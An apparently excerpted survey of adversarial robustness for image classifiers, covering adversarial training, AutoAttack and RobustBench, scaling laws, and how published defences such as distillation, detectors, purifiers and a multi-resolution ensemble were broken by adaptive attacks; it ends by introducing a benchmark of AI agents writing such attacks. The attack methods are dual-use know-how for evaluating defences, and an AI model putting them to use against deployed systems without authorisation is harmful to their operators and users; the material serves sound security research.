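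The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. In 2020, Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping alone could match most of the gains reported for newer training methods. The list kept by Croce and colleagues is consistent with this: Rice's entry has a robust accuracy of 53.42% and the original TRADES entry 53.08%, though Rice's network is twice as wide. Finding the peak requires attacking held-out images throughout training. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with 40-step PGD on a sample of test images, which lets the test set influence the model a little. They reserved the stronger AutoAttack test for the final score.

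Weight averaging is another remedy. After every step the trainer updates a second copy of the weights:

θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

The averaged copy is the one deployed. It reflects roughly the last 200 steps, which smooths out the jumps that individual batches cause. Averaging takes about twice the memory and a longer run. Debenedetti and colleagues paired it with 400 passes through the data because 100 are often too few for it to help.

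Extra data has helped most. Since 2021, most of it has come from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The entries on Croce and colleagues' list that use one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, show the change:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
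| With extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With images from a diffusion model | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With images from better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Other training details also changed between these entries, so the data may not account for the whole gain. Still, a gain of more than 13 points on one architecture is large for this field.

This result is slightly odd, because a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 has seen only the same 50,000 photographs. A plausible explanation is that generated images keep the network from memorising particular training pictures and the attacks on them. Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and other settings, then fitted a model to predict a network's robust accuracy from these settings. Generated data, the choice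 of loss and network size were the most useful predictors. The choice of loss and the use of averaging made a large difference without generated data but mattered much less with it, as one would expect if they had partly been making up for a shortage of images.

Debenedetti and colleagues also fell short of a published result when they rebuilt one leading recipe from its description and released code, reaching 59.92% where the original work reported 63.58%. They checked the implementation repeatedly and never found the cause. Since a careful rebuild can lose more than three points, gains of a point or two between papers deserve some suspicion.

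### Hardening large image encoders

Few groups could afford to adversarially train the largest vision models from scratch. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, that lies close to the embedding of matching text. Many systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder as their first stage, so an attack on the encoder can affect all of them.

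Researchers therefore fine-tune the finished encoder. An early method, TeCoA, attacks labelled ImageNet pictures and trains the encoder to keep each one near the text embedding of its class. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without labels. Write φ₀ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ for the copy in training:

min over φ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

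FARE trains CLIP's image encoder to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because the target is CLIP's own output, the hardened encoder can replace the original in a larger system without retraining the rest, and the training does not tie it to ImageNet's classes. The objective also preserves CLIP's mistakes. A small shift in the embedding is safe only if the later stages do not amplify it, and FARE's training does not control whether they do.

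### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Until 2020, the designers of a defence usually chose and tuned the attack that tested it. Croce and Hein replaced this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to adjust. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, recounts that when they reran the tests on more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy came out lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks:

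- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes. It raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, and accepts any wrong class.
- **APGD-T** uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a chosen class.
- **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, so useless gradients cannot stop it.

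The DLR loss deals with a specific failure. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but its probabilities become so extreme that cross-entropy rounds to zero and leaves no slope to follow. In its basic form, for an image with correct class y, the DLR loss is

−(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, the first being correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. With scores of 1,000, 700 and 400 it is still −0.5, so the attack has the same slope to work with.

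The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. Croce and colleagues give a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network from 2019. The network's accuracy under ordinary PGD was 58%. APGD-CE made it misclassify 19 of the 46 images it had classified correctly, leaving an accuracy of 54%. An untargeted attack with the DLR loss then made it misclassify one more, which reduced accuracy to 52%.

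Shortened versions of AutoAttack are common, which makes scores hard to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter for its models and uses a fixed quarter of the test images, which puts its scores about half a point above the official ones. Bartoldson and colleagues say a 40-step PGD test typically gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack does.

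### RobustBench's rules and records

RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack and welcomes stronger attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack itself flags a suspicious result. To keep a fixed test meaningful, Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if:

- its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero
- it gives the same output every time for the same input
- it does not solve an optimisation problem for each input

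They argue that defences which break these rules often only mask gradients, but they make an exception for defences with proven guarantees. The rules would exclude the noisy visual-cortex front end of Dapello and colleagues, the randomly initialised oscillators of Habibi and colleagues, and most purifiers that use diffusion models. Such models may be robust, but this leaderboard cannot establish it.

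According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% for Peng and colleagues' network in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

The next record is doubtful. Bunzel gives first place to MeanSparse, another 2024 method, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, but Croce and colleagues list the same model second, at 73.10%. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and replaces every activation close to its average with that average. This erases small disturbances, but it also makes the gradient zero wherever it acts, which can stall an attack. RobustBench is meant to list the best known robust accuracy for each model, so the most likely explanation is that someone found an attack that works despite the flattened gradients.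 The same discrepancy appears on the ℓ2 benchmark, where Bunzel puts a MeanSparse model at 87.28% but Croce and colleagues rank it below a model with 84.97%.

No result from 2026 has clearly raised the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first. Habibi and colleagues' oscillator model did worse than Bartoldson's in Habibi's own transfer test.

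For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel's top entry is again a MeanSparse model, built on the Swin-L transformer, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The same caution applies to the robust figure. Reznik and colleagues list a Swin-L without the MeanSparse step at 62.3% robust and 79.7% clean accuracy, but they used only 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about three points either way. Overall, the best ImageNet models classify about 60% of images correctly under this attack.

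### How far scaling can go

Since more data and larger networks helped, the obvious question is how much more of each it would take to finish the job. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a simple power law to the best of their 320 networks:

robust accuracy ∝ (training computation)^0.01

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would take a network from 60% to a little over 61%. But these runs used at most a million generated images, so the extra computation went mainly into larger networks, longer training and stronger training attacks.

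Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more. Their 238 training runs covered networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters, 5 million to 100 million generated images, and seven levels of image quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance F, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. Their best generator had an F of 1.65 and their worst 35.54. For a network with N parameters trained on D images, the fitted law for the loss under attack is

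L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third never shrinks, however large either becomes, unless the images improve. A separate fit converts the loss into accuracy under PGD:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Their record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images (300 million distinct) with an F of about 1.7. The three terms come to 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, and the predicted accuracy is about 74%. The third term, which a larger network or dataset cannot reduce, makes up four-fifths of the remaining loss. With images of that quality, predicted accuracy levels off at about 84% even for an infinitely large network and dataset. With perfect images, it levels off at about 90%.

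Progress towards those ceilings is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first two terms takes about 18 times the parameters and 20 times the images, which together require about 365 times the computation.

The law was useful at ordinary scales. It implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network. They recommend growing the network and the dataset at about the same rate. The result agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' view that robust learning is short of data, and it gives little support to the idea that CIFAR-10 networks have simply been too small.

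The headline estimate is more fragile. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that current methods would need around 10³⁰ operations to reach human performance, which they put at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024, and several hundred million times the computation behind their own record. The calculation extends a curve far beyond the data, right up to its ceiling, where a tiny error in the ceiling changes the answer completely. Their alternative formula, which fits more of the runs, puts the constant that sets the ceiling at 0.52 instead of 0.48. By the same conversion, the ceiling would then be about 87%, and no amount of computation would reach 90%. The estimate is therefore better read as a sign that current methods will not reach human performance than as a forecast of how long it will take,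 and a better training method would change the constants.

### When the attack changes the right answer

A ceiling below 100% could result from an error in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and reported their confidence. The three people then classified the clean versions.

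Their accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the attacked images, and each lost at least 21 points. If they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the difficult images correctly, so its overall accuracy would have been 85.31% under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. For instance, the attack had given a picture the visible features of a bird or a deer.

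For about 7% of the test set, an attack on a strongly robust network produced a change within 8/255 that altered what the image shows, which the benchmark assumes cannot happen. Without those images, the record network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The same problem can affect training. A ten-step PGD attack made one picture of a horse look as much like a dog as a horse, and adversarial training would still have trained the network to label it a horse.

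The human sample was very small, only three colleagues of the researchers, and they viewed tiny images. They saw only transfer attacks, which were designed to fool models, so the 90% figure does not measure human robustness. Its close match with the scaling law's 90% ceiling is suggestive, but the alternative formula gives 87%, so the match looks partly lucky. The examples of changed content are stronger evidence than either number, and they show that some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 are due to flaws in the test.

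### The price in clean accuracy

Leaderboards show a robust model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel's VanillaBench (July 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models on four RobustBench rankings, including one for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
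|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

A buyer who chooses a robust model gives up some accuracy on unattacked images compared with the best ordinary model. Adversarial training causes only part of this gap, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs and sometimes far more training data. CoCa, the ImageNet leader, was trained on billions of images.

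Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the training method, but the match is often loose. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, so Bunzel used a related one. For example, WideResNet-70-16, which is widely used on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Even when the architectures match exactly, the training data often differ, since many robust models were trained on extra or generated images and most of the ordinary networks were not. This difference probably makes the measured loss of accuracy too low.

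The averages also include models dating back to 2018. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Two of the 184 matched models are about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The ten most robust models on each ranking still trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

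A small gap in accuracy can mean many more errors in use. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting robust network misclassifies 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. An operator who switched to the robust network would see more than twelve times as many errors on clean images. The switch may be worthwhile if attacks are frequent and damaging, but may not be if they are rare.

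### What one norm and one budget leave out

A leaderboard score is robust accuracy at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole curve instead. For each test image they search for the smallest change that fools the network, and call its size d(x). The robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest fooling change is larger:

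ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Their main new attack adapts APGD to this task by shrinking the permitted budget whenever it fools the network and enlarging the budget whenever it fails. Since no single attack is best on every image, they built ensembles by repeatedly adding whichever attack tightened the curve most per extra run of the network. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and checked them on 13 others.

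Rankings depended heavily on the budget. Among 20 CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ2 attacks, 17 moved by at least five places as the budget varied. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues scored 66.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, behind two others at 67.8%. Yet it had the highest average robustness over the whole range of ℓ∞ budgets, so someone who expects perturbations larger than 8/255 might reasonably prefer it.

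The choice of norm matters even more. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 attacker tends to make large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels. The table gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images, using the lower of the AutoAttack and largest-ensemble results.

| Norm used in training | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ1 attack, 12 |
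|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The network in the first row has the best ℓ∞ curve, but an attack concentrated on a few pixels lowers its accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker who can choose between the norms will choose the one that lowers accuracy most, so the relevant figure for each network is its lowest accuracy across the norms. By that measure, the network trained only against ℓ2 attacks does best of the five, ahead of the one trained against three norms at once, though the two differ in more than their training norms.

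AutoAttack remains a strong test at a fixed budget. On the 13 held-out models, it beat the largest ensemble by 0.2 points on average at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and one ImageNet model scored 15.5% against the ensemble, compared with 20.3% against AutoAttack. Published ℓ2 scores are therefore probably slightly too high. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not fairly test defences that mask gradients, because every attack in the ensembles relies on them.

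Models do worse against wider mixtures of attacks. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst of these 180 combinations, the models did worse than random guessing. This standard is severe, but a determined attacker needs only one combination that works.

Training a network to resist small pixel changes can make it less robust to ordinary conditions. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the common corruptions in that collection, so fog is an exception, but it is one that matters for driverless cars.

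## Attempts to break particular defences

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so its scores are comparable, but it doesn't adapt to how a particular defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for any fixed attack, a designer can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. For example, rounding an ordinary network's class scores to very fine steps hardly changes its answers but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network is as vulnerable as before, and an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing its scores on two slightly different images.

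Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, would probably catch that trick. However, AutoAttack's designers had tested four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attack succeeded completely. Talluri describes another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It was designed for cases where one term of the loss outweighs the other. AutoAttack also cannot directly test a defence that rejects suspicious images instead of classifying them.

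An evaluator designing an adaptive attack first works out which part of the defence would have to fail. Published attacks that have broken defences are the best guide to doing this.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the strongest defences available. It trains one network while dividing its class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities instead of the original labels. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence withstood FGSM as well as the attack on which they had first tested it. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

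The network trains with its scores divided by a constant T but runs without the division, so its scores in use are far larger than normal. The usual loss then rounds to zero and the attack stalls. AutoAttack's DLR loss addresses this problem.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified the attack to scale the network's scores back down before computing the gradient, and made two other minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Three attacks in their other 2016 study succeeded on every image. Adversarial examples that fooled an undistilled network with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, so distillation had disrupted the original attack's calculations without removing the adversarial examples.

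### Ten detectors

Because classifying attacked images correctly had proved so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than believed even here.
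- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's weights. Five detectors then added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its weights. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and hopes that the attack transfers, as it did.

One of the detectors was a second network that had learned to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST digits it caught 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An informed attacker has two aims, to get the wrong class and to pass the detector, and the obvious approach is to add up one loss for each. This often fails because one loss can be thousands of times larger than the other. Carlini and Wagner instead treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, with the score

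(detector score + 1) × (highest class score)

Suppose the highest class score is 8. If the detector score is 0.5, the eleventh class scores 12 and wins, which means the detector rejects the image. If the detector score is −0.5, the eleventh class scores 4 and loses. An ordinary attack on this eleven-class classifier therefore achieves both aims at once. It succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

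On CIFAR-10 the detector was of little use even against an attacker unaware of it, since catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences, including detectors, gave little more protection than each one alone.

### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's own design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's threat model. The other two used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held.

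Gradients became useless in three ways, each with its own remedy:

- A gradient is shattered when some step of the calculation, such as rounding, has no useful slope. The evaluator runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- A gradient is stochastic when the defence makes random choices, so that one calculation reflects only one draw. The evaluator averages the gradient over many draws.
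- A gradient vanishes or explodes when the defence repeats a computation many times. The evaluator reformulates the search so that it does not have to differentiate through the loop.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient that an attacker would follow is zero. Against pixel changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), the designers reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust because the network trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

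The designers' own results contained a clue. Images made by attacking a different network lowered the 80% to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
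- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues shows the black-box sign, since transferred images fooled it more often than their white-box attack did.

Tramèr and colleagues describe an ensemble that kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, which limits any classifier to the 10% accuracy of guessing. The higher accuracy was a sign that the attack was too weak, but the designers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Their code passed the network's outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and strengthening the attack reduced accuracy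 at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Gradient masking can occur without these signs, and adversarial training does not always prevent it. Talluri cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask gradients at certain settings of its batch size, learning rate and stability weight β.

### From the parts of a defence to a loss function

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from recent leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, using only known techniques. They offered their results to the designers before publication, and the designers of twelve defences confirmed them.

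In their procedure, the evaluator first reads the paper and the code, looking for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable and for the one or two components on which its protection depends. The evaluator then writes a loss function that captures what an attacker needs from those components, tries the simplest search that could work, and adds complexity only to fix a failure the evaluator understands.

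One of the thirteen defences shows how the loss follows from the parts. It is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the class scores respond. Call the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score the lead. The detector rejects the image if

lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies

is too large. Suppose that a normal photograph has a lead of 5, which noise reduces to 4, so the difference is 1. Ordinary PGD makes the wrong class as confident as possible, perhaps with a lead of 40 that falls to 15 under noise, and the difference of 25 gives the image away. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change has the opposite problem. It stops just across the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, and noise pushes most copies back, for an average lead of −6 and a difference of 6.1.

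The classifier's prediction for a successful adversarial image must therefore be as confident and as stable under noise as its prediction for a normal photograph. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to match all the class scores of a real photograph from the wrong class, rather than maximise that class's score. The detector, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of these attacks. Averaging over the noise during the search reduced this to zero.

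A loss function can also fail because raising it does not bring the attacker closer to success. Another of the defences had one detector per class, and the detector for the predicted class had to accept the image. Its designers attacked it by first fooling the classifier and then seeking a high score from any detector except the true class's. This could waste the attack's budget, because it doesn't help if the "cat" detector accepts an image that the classifier has labelled "dog". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

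The table gives five of the thirteen cases, all on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Defence | Weakness of the original test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that switch abruptly, with adversarial training | Its gradients were valid only over tiny distances | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients | 57% | under 5% |
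| Random deletion and reconstruction of pixels | It used one random draw per gradient | 35% | 15% |
| Mixing the input with other images | It averaged failed attacks instead of gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class | It could spend its budget on the wrong detector | 30% | 11% |

An evaluator also has to find out where any remaining robustness comes from. The fourth defence in the table used an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% robust accuracy by itself, so mixing in other images added almost nothing. In the pixel-deletion defence, training on damaged images apparently made the classifier's features slightly more robust, though much less than its designers had claimed. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

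Some robustness claims are implausible even without testing. One defence reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to change which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues included the defence's image-compression step in their attack and fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

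### Cleaning images with generative models

PixelDefend, an early purifier, used an image-generating network to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical because they expected the gradient to vanish over such a long computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked the system by running the purifier forwards and approximating its gradient, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

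Purification is based on the assumption that adversarial images are unnatural. Athalye and colleagues tested this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one its generator can produce. They found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect purifier would return these digits unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them. The real purifier was imperfect, which accidentally made it harder to attack, and their best attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

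Current purifiers mostly use diffusion models:

1. Add random noise to the input, enough to drown a small adversarial change.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Classify the result.

More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture, so the amount has to be a compromise.

Diffusion purifiers are difficult to test. Computing an exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so testers have often approximated it. The noise also means that the same input produces a different cleaned image each time. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had used flawed gradients and judged each image from a single run. With correct gradients and proper sampling, the robustness collapsed, even in versions that take a majority vote over several runs. Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with DiffHammer,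 a framework for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

Sampling matters because an attacker may be able to submit an image more than once. If an attacked image fools the system in one run out of ten, the system will usually pass a single-run test on that image. An attacker who submits it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of fooling the system at least once. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs per image.

Repeated runs can also make a harmless random error look like an attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a random classifier that misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting an unaltered image 50 times has a 92% chance of producing at least one mistake. In a fair test, evaluators therefore submit clean images equally often and report both the error rate per run and the chance of at least one error. A majority vote removes occasional errors but does not help against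 an image that fools most runs, which is the kind attackers try to find using correct averaged gradients. Some defences with proven guarantees also use diffusion denoising, but those guarantees rest on statistics, not on which attacks have failed.

### The dispute over the multi-resolution ensemble

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with high scores and no adversarial training. It has three parts:

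- The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy has random noise, a small shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour. The idea comes partly from the small movements of the human eye.
- Several layers of the network each make their own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that an attack which makes the final layer classify a dog as a car leaves many earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.
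- A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one very confident layer cannot decide the result.

Suppose an attack on an image of a dog has fooled one layer, which scores "dog" 2 and "car" 12. A second layer scores them 6 and 3, and a third scores them 5 and 3. A simple average wrongly favours "car", by 6 to 4.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves "dog" and "car" with −10 and 0 in the first layer, 0 and −3 in the second, and 0 and −2 in the third. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which is 0 for both here. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class, in this case the median. "Dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −2, so the answer is "dog".

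Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the model also produced recognisable changes to images, such as features of the target class, which the researchers took as a sign of real robustness.

In November 2024, a team that included Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy of multi-resolution self-ensembles to nearly zero. The attack ran in rounds, and a bug applied the perturbation limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found changes of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after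 three. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, which is enough to obscure the image. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days of Fort finding it.

The corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, added a second group of authors who had been testing the defence independently. They trained the model from its published code and attacked 100 images from each collection, repeating every test ten times because of the randomness. In the table, each attack after plain PGD adds to the one in the row above.

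| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Choosing the better of this attack and the second group's attack for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average during the search, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. With 100 images, the sampling error is about three points, which is far too small to affect the conclusion.

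Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation. They altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the altered network. The attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time. Designers can run this kind of test on their own evaluations because it doesn't require a better attack for comparison.

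Fort showed that the first re-evaluation was invalid and that the defence keeps some accuracy within the proper perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues showed that AutoAttack overstated the released model's accuracy by about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. They also showed that recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness, because this model produces them and is still easy to fool.

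A larger version of the model, which combines predictions from 54 layers, kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack. This does not contradict the 13.6%, since both the model and the attack were different. The result remains open, because Fort called his figure preliminary and Zhang and colleagues did not test that version.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea and gave them a short list of possible classes. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two selected pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, though Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect on about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. An effect of that size could not explain a 51-point gap, and Zhang and colleagues report that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

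### Attacks by AI agents

Breaking a defence used to take days or weeks of an expert's time, and most defences never got that attention. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

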